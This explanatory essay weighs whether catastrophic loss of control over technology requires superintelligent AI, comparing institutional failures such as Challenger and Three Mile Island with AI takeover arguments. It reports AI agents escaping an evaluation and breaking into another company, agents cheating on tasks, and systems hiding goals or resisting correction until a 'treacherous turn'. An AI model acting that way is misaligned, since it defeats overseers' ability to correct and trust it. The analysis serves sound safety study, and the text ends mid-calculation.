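# Does catastrophic loss of control over powerful technology require superintelligent AI, or is ordinary human failure enough?

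## What it means to lose control of a technology

The people responsible for a technology lose control of it when they can no longer reliably make it do what they intend, or stop what it is doing. This was happening long before advanced artificial intelligence. Laboratories have let dangerous germs out, armed forces have come close to setting off nuclear weapons by mistake, and intelligence agencies have lost both their secrets and the hacking tools they wrote. In recent years, though, "loss of control" has come to refer mostly to the fear that an AI system will one day act against its makers' wishes and nobody will be able to stop it.

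Writers disagree about whether a catastrophic loss of control requires superintelligent AI or whether ordinary human failure is enough. Some hold that the long record of leaks and near misses already shows how a disaster would happen, and that powerful AI is one more technology for fallible organizations to mishandle. Others reply that people recover from accidents because accidents don't resist their efforts, and that only an opponent smarter than humanity could make a loss of control permanent. Still others trust well-run institutions to keep ordinary failures small. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a good part of it comes from people using "control", "catastrophe" and "enough" in different senses.

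### Setting goals and reaching them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain, and then to attain them reliably. By this definition, people don't control a lottery they hope to win, because they can't win it reliably. They don't control the sunrise either, because it happens whatever they do. The definition is meant to cover governments and large laboratories as well as cars. In everyday speech, a person controls a thing when it does what the person wants, as a car does when the driver turns the wheel. That sense fits a government or a large laboratory badly, since nobody in charge of one moves its parts by hand.

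Chin and colleagues define control separately for each goal. They write f(g, s) = yes when a system s gives a high chance of reaching a goal g, and someone is in control of g if they have at least one such system available. A person or an organization can therefore control one goal while losing control of another. With a dangerous technology, the goal that matters is usually a simple one, such as keeping a virus inside the building or ensuring that a warhead does not go off unless somebody with authority orders it.

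Control requires four things, according to Chin and colleagues, who draw on management theory and on cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation. First, someone must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change. A state with a deadlocked parliament lacks this ability. It still has its ministries, budget and civil service, but it cannot decide what to do with them because no bill can get enough votes.

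Control also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening that repeats as the world changes. A break anywhere in the loop can be fatal. On Air France Flight 447, ice crystals temporarily obstructed the airspeed sensors, the readings became unreliable, and the aircraft ended up completely out of control.

Control also requires capacity, which cybernetics calls "requisite variety". A system needs a response for each kind of disturbance that its surroundings can produce. A heater may be too weak for a blizzard, or strong enough but attached to a thermostat that takes one reading a year. Control depends on the capacity actually in use, which can be well below the nominal capacity. In 2014, for example, the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, so Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians when an incident occurred outside those hours.

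The last requirement is alignment, meaning that the parts of a system pursue goals that serve the whole. Wells Fargo rewarded staff for the number of extra accounts that customers opened, and staff responded by opening fake ones. Misalignment can also arise without dishonesty, even between computer programs. Two Amazon booksellers each ran an automatic repricing program, and together the programs pushed the price of one book above $23 million.

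These requirements conflict. Rules that keep staff aligned also limit what they may do when something unexpected happens, so an organization cannot maximize every requirement at once. Chin and colleagues conclude that nobody ever has absolute control. A shepherd with a dog, for example, controls the flock without controlling each sheep.

Losing control does not always cause harm. A truck that skids on a wet road is out of control for a few seconds, but the driver may well recover and arrive on time. On the *Titanic*, the loss of control escalated. The ship would have stayed afloat if the iceberg had opened four of its watertight compartments, but it opened five. Even then, enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation would probably have saved the passengers. Most of them died because the failure continued past every stage at which someone might have stopped it.

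In this framework, humans can lose control of a technology such as AI without anything else taking control of it. When a driver steals a delivery truck, the company loses control of it to the driver. When the driver dies at the wheel, the company also loses control, but nobody gains it. People can be badly hurt in either case.

The definition is too broad, since it covers both a tourist missing a flight and a liner sinking. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control through AI far below superintelligence, and that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. That is correct, but such a broad definition almost guaranteed that conclusion, and it leaves open how bad the losses can get. The framework is more useful for finding which part broke.

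Safety engineers use a similarly broad idea of losing control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) applies a method from safety-critical industries that treats an accident as a loss of control, meaning that the controls no longer keep the system within safe limits. This can happen even when every component behaves exactly as its designers intended, because the components can interact in unsafe ways.

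### The narrower usage in AI policy

People who write AI policy usually use "loss of control" in a much more specific sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a large group of experts, reserves the term for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It distinguishes these scenarios from the mistakes and unwanted behaviour of present systems. It focuses on active loss, where an AI system undermines the people overseeing it, and mostly sets aside passive loss, where people hand over so many decisions that their oversight weakens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers both, provided there is "no clear path to regaining control".

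Other definitions drop that condition. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could include cases where control is easily recovered. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, observe that a literal reader could apply this wording to a coding agent that wiped a company's database after its users had told it to change nothing, though they doubt that the drafters intended this. (An AI agent is a model that uses tools to take actions over many steps.)

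Writers also disagree about how capable the machine must be. In the literature that Stix and colleagues surveyed, some definitions refer explicitly to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Defining loss of control as the escape of a superintelligence answers this report's question in advance, because the definition already requires superintelligence. Older industries don't offer a settled usage either. In the nuclear field, "loss of control" can mean a runaway chain reaction or a misplaced radioactive source.

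Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the *International AI Safety Report 2026* definition and divides cases where regaining control is extremely costly but possible into adversarial and accidental losses. In an adversarial loss, an AI system works deliberately against the people trying to contain it. In an accidental loss, automated systems might interact too fast for anyone to step in, or a society might depend on AI for so long that it forgets how to manage without it. Even this narrow definition therefore includes losses that look a lot like ordinary failure. Gruetzemacher argues that accidental losses stop once somebody breaks the links between the systems involved, much as a stock exchange halts trading in a crash, whereas an adversary adapts to whatever the responders try and may leave dormant copies of itself behind.

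### How severe and how persistent

Stix and colleagues tried to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. They read 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 that described an outcome concretely enough to estimate its cost. They then rated these scenarios by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop both the AI system from doing further harm and any harmful process it has already started. It does not include how hard it is to repair the damage afterwards.

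Stix and colleagues derived three grades from this. A "deviation" costs little to stop and does less than about $1.4 billion of damage, a threshold they took from a United States government risk assessment and adjusted for inflation. The wiped database is a deviation, so they would not call it loss of control. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, though perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded. The other four are "strict" loss of control, which is total and permanent, and all four end in human extinction.

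The two axes are an improvement, but the graph built on them is less of one. The bounded grade runs from $1.4 billion to about $550 trillion, the top of the scale, a factor of almost 400,000. Damage on the scale of a bad hurricane would share a grade with the death of a billion people. Because the scenarios rarely gave any detail about persistence, Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both axes. Every point therefore sits on the diagonal, and the graph cannot show the cases most in dispute, which are events that are very severe but brief, or mild but unstoppable. For example, a pandemic might kill a great many people and then end, while a leaked secret might do little harm even though nobody can make it secret again.

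### Superintelligence and two grades of catastrophe

The standard definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), is an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields include dealing with people and showing good judgment as well as doing original science. A program that outperforms every mathematician but judges people poorly does not meet this definition, so an AI system can be powerful and dangerous while falling well short of superintelligence.

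Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence. They achieve things that no individual could, but they are not intellects, and they do much worse than a single brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. If large organizations did qualify, every industrial accident would be a failure of superintelligence, and the distinction between superintelligence and ordinary human failure would disappear.

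In this dispute, a "catastrophe" is harm on the scale of very many deaths or the collapse of vital systems, from which humanity could still recover. United States law similarly describes global catastrophic risk in terms of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. Bostrom made this distinction in *Existential Risks* (2002), which defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years do not meet that definition. Bostrom calls such disasters "endurable" because humanity as a whole could eventually recover, though many of the individuals caught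 up in them would not. He adds that this does not make them acceptable.

The existential definition also covers outcomes other than extinction. Gruetzemacher notes that if people could never regain control over AI, humanity might survive indefinitely at the margins, or under a bad order that nobody can change.

### The ordinary routes

Without any superintelligence, people lose control of a technology in a handful of familiar ways:

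- An accident, in which equipment or a procedure fails and the technology does something that nobody chose.
- An escape, in which something able to spread by itself, such as a virus or a computer worm, gets past its containment, the physical, technical and procedural barriers that keep it where it belongs.
- A leak or theft, which puts knowledge, a design or a working copy in the wrong hands. The owners still have theirs and may not notice for years.
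- Misuse by an insider, someone with every right to be in the room who turns the technology to a purpose of their own.
- A false alarm, in which the machinery works and the staff follow the rules, but they are responding to an attack that is not happening.

The routes to losing control often combine, as when an insider steals the technology. After theft or insider misuse, someone with a purpose controls the technology, whereas after an accident or an escape no one does.

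### Three questions inside one

The dispute can be divided into three questions. Can people lose control of a technology when no superintelligence is involved? Can the result be catastrophic? Can it be irreversible, meaning that humanity never recovers?

Flight 447 and the *Titanic* show that people can lose control of a technology without superintelligence, and no serious participant in the debate denies it. Whether the result can be catastrophic can be studied too, because dangerous technologies have a long record of failures, and people can examine how far each one went and what stopped it. Irreversibility is harder to study because no historical record contains a human extinction, so the case has to rest on argument and extrapolation from smaller events. It is also easy to confuse permanent loss of control with permanent harm to humanity. A published secret can't be made secret again,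 for example, but the world usually carries on. A catastrophe is existential if humanity cannot recover from it, whether or not anyone regains control of the original technology.

Someone can consistently answer yes, yes and no, which is roughly the position of those who think it takes a superior intelligence to make a disaster final. Someone who answers yes to all three thinks ordinary failure alone could make it final.

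Much of the remaining confusion is about necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot happen without it, and sufficient if the outcome always follows from it. Oxygen is necessary for a wood fire but not sufficient, because the wood must also be ignited. Chin and colleagues' four requirements are each necessary for control, so the failure of any one is sufficient for losing at least some control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that an AI system's capability to undermine human control is "not sufficient" for a loss of control. The system must also have a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

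The claim that catastrophic loss of control requires superintelligence means that superintelligence is necessary, so one credible route to catastrophe without it would refute the claim. Proof that a superintelligence would certainly defeat humanity would not support the claim, because it would show only that superintelligence is sufficient. People who say ordinary failure is enough mean that some ordinary failure, given a dangerous enough technology and enough bad luck, could lead to catastrophe without superintelligence. They don't mean that ordinary failure is always sufficient, which would be false because most laboratory accidents and false alarms have led to nothing worse than an inquiry. Their weaker claim can be true even if superintelligence is by far the more likely cause of catastrophe.

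## The view that ordinary human and institutional failure is enough

People who think ordinary failure is enough begin with organizations rather than machines. Their case draws on sociology, safety engineering and AI policy. Hardly anyone sets it out in full, but it comes to five premises:

1. People run dangerous technologies through organizations, and organizations make mistakes.
2. The safeguards against those mistakes often fail together.
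3. The chance of a serious failure accumulates over the years and over the number of places that hold the technology.
4. If the technology is dangerous enough, some serious failures are catastrophic.
5. Nothing in this chain of events depends on an intelligent machine.

On this view, a catastrophic loss of control can happen without superintelligence, and probably will if people keep the technology for long enough. Much of the evidence supports only the first claim, that it can happen.

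### Accidents that come with the system

The sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known case that some systems will fail whoever runs them. *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have an accident. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot follow. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so fast that there is little time to intervene. Perrow called such an accident "normal," even if it is rare, because it comes from the structure of the system and better staff would not have prevented it.

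Perrow's leading example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. It began when a relief valve, which should open to let pressure out of the reactor system and then close again, stuck open. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the confusing and partly contradictory readings that the operators then faced. Two pressure gauges, for example, disagreed. The operators also didn't notice that a valve in the emergency feedwater lines, which supply backup cooling water, was closed, because a yellow maintenance tag covered the panel lights that showed its position (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*). They had trained for expected faults, and this combination was not among them. They made their decisions while misunderstanding the reactor's condition,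 and part of the core melted.

At Three Mile Island, several everyday problems, including a stuck valve and a badly placed tag, interacted in a way that nobody could work out while it was happening. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, treat this as the mark of a normal accident. When only a single component breaks, the operators can usually see what has gone wrong.

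Perrow thought that reorganizing the plant would not have solved the problem. Decentralizing would loosen the coupling but make the plant more complex, while centralizing would make it simpler but more tightly coupled. A large organization can't do both at once, so it keeps at least one of the properties that lead to accidents.

The theory has an obvious gap in that it does not predict when accidents will happen. Williams and Yampolskiy quote a group of safety researchers who reply that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes", because the accident may be due long after the system has been retired. High-reliability theorists, who study organizations that run hazardous operations for years with very few serious accidents, make a similar point. To argue that an accident will happen in our lifetimes, and not just sooner or later, Perrow's followers need numbers that the theory does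 not supply.

### How a warning becomes normal

The operators at Three Mile Island did not know what was wrong, whereas engineers had documented the fault in the space shuttle *Challenger* before the accident.

The space shuttle *Challenger* was lost because of its O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of its booster rockets. Engineers had found erosion on the seals after earlier flights, but with each safe return the erosion looked more acceptable. On the evening of 27 January 1986, with temperatures below freezing in the forecast, engineers from the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against launching the next morning in an emergency teleconference with NASA officials. Managers at both organizations decided to launch anyway. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

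The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger for years and called what had happened the normalization of deviance, in which a breach of safety rules comes to seem normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. She found that the people who approved the launch were experienced and sincerely believed it was safe, because their organization had spent years giving them reasons to believe it. By the end, engineers who wanted to stop a launch had to prove that it was unsafe, when the people who wanted to launch should have had to prove that it was safe. Her account differs from the usual story, in which managers knowingly gamble with other people's lives and the remedy is to find and fire them.

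This drift seems to be common. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies across oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found signs of it in every industry.

There is some disagreement about what drives the drift. Hendrycks and colleagues use *Challenger* and the 1986 explosion at the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl to argue that disasters happen even without competition, since the space race had largely faded and the Soviet state had no commercial rival. But both organizations were still under pressure to hurry. NASA had already postponed the launch several times. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the operators at Chernobyl ran a safety test many hours late, with a night shift that didn't recognize the danger, because nearby factories needed the power to meet their end-of-quarter quotas. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose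 that governments might eventually put general-purpose AI under public control to stop companies racing. This might well stop the race, but it wouldn't necessarily remove the pressure to hurry, since Chernobyl was also under public control.

### Two sums

The premises about safeguards and accumulation are partly arithmetic.

Suppose five barriers stand between a dangerous technology and a disaster, and each barrier fails on one occasion in 100. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail on the same occasion is

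(1/100)^5 = 1/10,000,000,000,

or one in 10 billion. With one such occasion every day, the average wait for a disaster would be about 27 million years.

Now add a common cause, a single fault that defeats all five barriers at once. It might be a power failure, or a budget cut that leaves every maintenance crew short of people. Say it occurs on one occasion in 1,000. Writing c for the chance of the common cause and q for the chance that a given barrier fails without it, the chance of disaster is

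c + (1 − c) × q^5 = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0000000001 ≈ 0.001.

That is ten million times the first figure, and the average wait falls from 27 million years to less than three years. A sixth barrier of the same kind would make practically no difference, because it would reduce only the part of the risk that was already negligible. Even if the common cause were a thousand times rarer, at one occasion in a million, it would still account for nearly all of the risk.

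Organizations do make the first calculation. Kroll and colleagues, following Perrow, describe how engineers multiply a series of small component probabilities, often taken from the manufacturer, and then ignore the tiny result. They also give examples of a single fault that gets past safeguards. On one shuttle mission, a crack in a sensor circuit turned one kind of electronic part into another, and the separate control modules each interpreted the sensors differently. In 2024, a faulty data update to a popular security program crashed computers around the world that were running it as a safeguard, which disrupted transport networks and financial markets.

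The second sum is about time. If the yearly chance of a disaster is p and stays the same, the chance of at least one disaster in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the risk of a disaster is 1% a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 1 − 0.99^50 = 1 − 0.605 = 0.395, or about 40%. The chance passes one half in the 69th year. If ten separate sites each carry the same 1% annual risk, the chance of at least one disaster within 50 years is over 99%.

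The formula assumes that p never changes, but safety work tries to change it. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every decade, the chance of a disaster in 50 years is about 18%, and it stays at about 18% however long people keep the technology. A small yearly risk grows into a near certainty only if it stops falling. Vaughan's work gives a reason to expect the risk to rise instead. In a drifting organization, every year without a disaster raises the next year's risk, while the people inside take that year as evidence that the risk has gone down.

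### AI companies as ordinary organizations

Hendrycks and colleagues applied this argument to AI in 2023. They listed four sources of catastrophic AI risk: malicious use, competitive races, "rogue AIs", and organizational accidents, which arise because the systems are complex and the organizations building them are fallible. They compared AI with nuclear power, where accidents still happen even though engineers have a well-established theory of how a reactor works and test the components to extremes. AI developers have no comparable theory of why their models behave as they do.

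Hendrycks and colleagues drew their example of an actual accident from OpenAI. During a code cleanup, researchers there mistakenly flipped the sign of the reward they were using to train a model, so training favored what it should have discouraged. Nobody stopped the training overnight, and the model learned to write hateful and sexually explicit text. The accident was minor, but they used it to suggest what a similar slip might do in a more dangerous system. They also pointed out that developers could not get a leaked model back, because it is easy to copy. Both points are reasonable, but in 2023 the catastrophic version was still hypothetical.

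They also wrote a short story that follows the pattern of the *Challenger* disaster, but with software. A company's chief risk officer warns that the safeguards against misuse won't hold for the next model. The other executives release it anyway, and a hacker gets further into a bank than anyone had before, but fails. The officer sees this as a warning, while the executives see it as proof that the safeguards work. When the officer asks to delay the following model, the chief executive replies that the officer said the same thing last time and it turned out fine. Terrorists then use that model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

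Barkett and colleagues (2026) argue that real AI companies show the same pattern. They look for four mechanisms, the first of which is production pressure. In AI, this pressure comes from competition among a handful of leading companies and from the rivalry between the United States and China. Anyone who wants to delay a release has to justify it, much as the Thiokol engineers did.

Past success can also create false assurance. Developers run a model through standard tests, release it, see no disaster, and conclude that both the model and the tests were sound. Each uneventful release makes it harder to ask for stricter tests of the next model, even though that model is more capable. Barkett and colleagues note that this worry is no longer hypothetical, since in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and broke into another company's systems.

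Vaughan's term "structural secrecy" describes how ordinary divisions of labor keep safety information from the people who could act on it. At Three Mile Island, the relevant knowledge existed within the organization but never reached the people who needed it. Barkett and colleagues argue that in AI companies, safety teams work apart from product teams and under different incentives, and testers can document a problem but have no power to delay the release. They cite safety researchers who have left leading companies and said publicly that those companies put products first.

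Finally, independent oversight weakens. The precedent is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019 after flight-control software acted on faulty sensor data and repeatedly pushed the nose down. During development, Boeing had given the software more authority but let it rely on a single sensor. Boeing employees, acting on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, did much of the safety analysis that the regulator was supposed to oversee. AI companies police themselves even more than Boeing did, since they write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed. Barkett and colleagues think this mechanism is perhaps the furthest along of the four.

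They acknowledge several weaknesses in their case. Complete evidence of normalized deviance exists only after a disaster, so they can show that conditions at AI companies are consistent with it, but not that it is happening. A company that rewrites its safety policy may be gradually accepting more risk or learning from experience. They propose checking whether the revisions follow new safety findings or competitors' moves, but they have not yet done this. They also concede that AI developers know far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, and that an O-ring is much easier to inspect than a model.

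A more serious problem is how they chose their cases. They picked three famous disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly. As they acknowledge, these cases show how drift works, but not how often it ends badly. Many organizations presumably cut corners for decades and never have a disaster, and nobody can say how dangerous the four mechanisms are without counting those organizations too.

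Not everyone who studies AI as an organizational problem is worried about catastrophe. Kroll and colleagues apply the same lessons from *Challenger* and Chernobyl, but they reject talk of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, and they think speculation about future superintelligence draws attention away from how real systems fail. Many of their AI examples involve harm to particular groups, such as a healthcare algorithm that underestimated how sick Black patients were. They accept that AI systems can fail the way reactors do, but they don't argue that such a failure could threaten civilization.

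In one version of the view, people use a highly capable AI to take power. Arguments about AI takeover usually assume a single system that also makes its own plans and understands what power would do for it, but a person could supply both. A government agency, for example, might use a system that was superb at hacking and persuasion, but had no ambitions, to take over rivals' networks and then the agency's own country. This danger could arrive earlier than takeover by an AI acting on its own, because the AI would need only the capability and not the independent agency. That is a fair point about who has to do the planning, but it gives less support to the claim that *ordinary* failure is enough, since the person succeeds only by having a machine that outperforms the best human experts at several of the things that bring power.

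### Control handed over, with nothing broken

In all these cases something goes wrong: a valve sticks, a manager overrules an engineer, or somebody misuses a tool. Other writers think that people could lose control even if every system worked properly and everyone behaved sensibly.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, call this structural risk. They illustrate it with the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilize its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped turn a crisis into a world war even though the trains ran as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off. AI might make conditions between nuclear powers more dangerous, for example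 by helping one state find another's hidden missiles and submarines. The second state would then be under pressure to strike early in a crisis, and a war could follow in which no AI system took part.

They also give a structural explanation for an accident that looked purely technical. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brakes to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brakes off because they feared that a car that braked too readily would look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was considering closing their unit. Different engineers under the same pressure might well have produced the same outcome.

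In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a slower loss of control, which he calls "going out with a whimper". Machine learning is very good at pursuing goals that people can measure, and much worse at pursuing the things they actually care about. For instance, reducing reported crime is easier than reducing actual crime. As companies and governments rely more on such systems, their measured results improve but become less meaningful. People notice problems and adjust the targets, until the systems become too complicated for them to adjust.

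The second half of the essay describes "going out with a bang." Training may produce systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well only while that helps them gain influence. Then, during a war or some other shock, automated systems fail one after another and the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating. Christiano admits that this might look like any other collapse of a complex system. The key difference is that people are left facing powerful systems they probably can't get rid of, so this scenario is not really about ordinary failure.

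The first scenario is not entirely about ordinary failure either. In the discussion below the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that readers were picturing a gentle decline, when both scenarios end with AI systems in control of military force. Christiano agreed that there had been a miscommunication about how things end, and said that the "whimper" is misleading in one sense, because it may last only briefly before much more powerful AI arrives.

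Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the most developed account of a slow loss of control. Economies and governments, they point out, need people. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national output for over a century. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. This dependence keeps institutions roughly in line with what people want, even when voting and protest achieve little. If AI does the work more cheaply, the dependence weakens. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some governments that live on oil revenue. Control could be lost this way without any AI system plotting to take it, because each company or ministry hands over more tasks when its competitors do.

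At first people might become richer while having less and less say, and later they might be unable to afford land, energy or food. Kulveit and colleagues think the process would be effectively irreversible and could end in extinction. They expect the obvious remedies to shift the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and shares out the money, citizens depend on the state for their income and lose much of their leverage over it.

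Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. In her scenario for 2040, AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem alone might be manageable. She compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, which do little individually but add up.

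The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that both accounts include only the feedback that makes things worse. They leave out meaningful opposition, although people have historically organized and fought over new technologies. The objection is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't coordinate to stop the process, and answer that economic power would help companies shape both politics and public opinion. Their answer gives a reason resistance might fail, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail everywhere and for good, which is close to what an irreversible outcome requires. Even with opposition, Jedlička expects that the conflict over AI could itself be severe.

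None of these accounts requires a scheming superintelligence, but the slow ones do require powerful AI. Kulveit and colleagues assume machines that are more competitive than people in almost every role in society. Without that assumption, institutions would go on needing people. Such machines might fall short of superintelligence, since an employer may prefer a worker who is merely as good and much cheaper. Gradual disempowerment still depends on intelligent machines, though, unlike the cases of Three Mile Island and the railways of 1914.

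### What its supporters would do about it

The two sums can guide the choice of remedies. If common causes dominate the risk, adding more barriers of the same kind does little, and it is more useful to find out what the existing ones have in common. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend layers of defense with different strengths and weaknesses, along with loose coupling, so that a fault in one part is less likely to spread. They often compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each covering the holes in the next. Kroll and colleagues dislike this comparison because it treats failures as random. They prefer to remove the hazard by design, and they warn that extra layers create new interactions.

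Most of the proposals for countering drift concern who has the power to say no. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to be able to stop a release and to report outside the chain of command that is under pressure to ship. They want managers to answer safety objections in writing. They also propose an independent body to investigate AI accidents and publish everything it finds, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for American aviation. Each new model would need its own evidence of safety, whatever happened with the last one. Kroll and colleagues caution that official critics have little effect when everybody knows that their dissent is a formality.

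Structural pressures need collective remedies, since a company or country that slows down alone may lose its place to another. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore look to shared rules and institutions, and cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as proof that countries sometimes succeed in creating them. For gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, taxing the revenue it generates and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

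Few of these measures depend on anyone working out how to give an AI system the right goals, so inspectors can start work right away, which is one practical attraction of the view. But the measures are aimed at mistakes and bad incentives, and might do little against a system that was actively trying to get around them.

### From accident to catastrophe

Most of the argument is well supported. Organizations make mistakes, safeguards share weaknesses, and risk accumulates unless it falls fast enough. But the argument also depends on some of the resulting failures being catastrophic, and the famous case studies provide very little evidence for that. The *Challenger* disaster killed seven people, and a shuttle launch failure could never have killed a large part of humanity, however badly NASA ran the program.

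The yearly risk of catastrophe is the number of serious accidents in a year multiplied by the share of them that become catastrophic. A 1% yearly risk could mean one serious accident a year, of which one in 100 becomes a catastrophe. If the share is one in 10,000 instead, the chance of a catastrophe over 50 years falls from about 40% to about 0.5%, with the same number of accidents. Perrow and Vaughan explain why accidents keep happening, but they say much less about the share that become catastrophic, which depends mainly on the technology and how far its damage can spread.

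For some technologies the share is clearly not zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives two historical examples of catastrophe: the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population, and the 1918 influenza, which killed between 50 and 100 million people. Nobody planned either of them, so harm on a vast scale does not require an intelligent opponent. But neither began with a failed safeguard. Supporters of this view must also show that organizations hold things capable of comparable harm and lose control of them often enough to matter. That is plausible for some pathogens and for nuclear weapons. Evidence about O-rings can't establish it, so it has to be shown from the record of those technologies.

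It is even harder to show that ordinary failure would cause a permanent catastrophe. Grey and Segerie cite an argument that a collapse from which civilization never recovers is possible but extremely unlikely. Kasirzadeh describes a permanent loss, but includes the lack of recovery in the definition of the hypothesis. Kulveit and colleagues also describe one, but it results from machines making human work unnecessary. Supporters of the view make a good case that ordinary failure alone could cause a catastrophe, but one from which humanity could recover. Their arguments for irreversible loss rely mainly on advanced AI.

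## The view that only a superior intelligence makes the loss final

People who hold this view agree that organizations make mistakes, sometimes deadly ones, but they think past accidents are the wrong model for the worst case because nothing that escaped had a mind. A virus that gets out of a laboratory can't deliberately evade the people looking for it, and a warhead that falls into a field stays there. If one response fails, people can try another without an opponent working out how to defeat them.

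An AI system smarter than its overseers could plan several moves ahead, behave well until it was safe to stop, hide copies of itself, and change its methods when people countered the old ones. If it won, nobody could correct the mistake.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make this case. Both describe an AI system that acquires goals nobody intended, has reasons to resist correction, and gains enough power to do so, leaving humanity without a second try.

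### Unintended goals and reasons to hide them

Bostrom starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Intelligence helps an agent achieve its goals but doesn't make those goals decent, so a brilliant machine might aim only to make paperclips.

This shows only that bad goals are possible. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they are likely, because developers grow AI systems rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system's answers score well, and nobody writes in the goals. They compare this with evolution, which favored ancestors who reproduced and left people with a taste for sweet food. People later invented sweeteners with no calories. A system trained to be helpful might likewise end up pursuing something that merely accompanied helpfulness during training.

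Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, rejects this argument in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. He thinks that computers have no goals apart from their instructions, so a superintelligent one would just wait for input, and any other behavior would be a bug. But the argument only requires a machine that works steadily toward a result nobody wanted, with or without desires of its own, and a bug could produce one. Kaplan points out that the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 were still trying to finish their assigned task. That offers little reassurance, because they attacked a bystander to do it.

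Bostrom, building on work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, argues that very different goals call for some of the same means. A system with the goal of proving theorems and one with the goal of selling shoes would both do better with more money and computing power. Both would fail if somebody switched them off or rewrote their goals, so both have a reason to resist correction, even without any fear of death or love of power.

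The reasoning applies best to systems that pursue large results over a long time, and much less to one that finishes a small job and stops. There is some early evidence for it. Looking back on the year since the book came out, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe swarms of AI agents that coordinated to acquire resources and internet access and to cheat on their tasks. (So8res is Soares's username.)

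A system with a reason to resist correction also has a reason to conceal it. In what Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", an AI cooperates while it is weak, because its overseers would otherwise correct it, and stops once they no longer can. This makes good behavior in tests poor evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new system is misaligned, and that a sound system always passes the test. If the test catches 99% of misaligned systems, a pass cuts the chance of misalignment to about 0.25%. But if a misaligned system recognizes the test and behaves itself 99% of the time, the chance after a pass is

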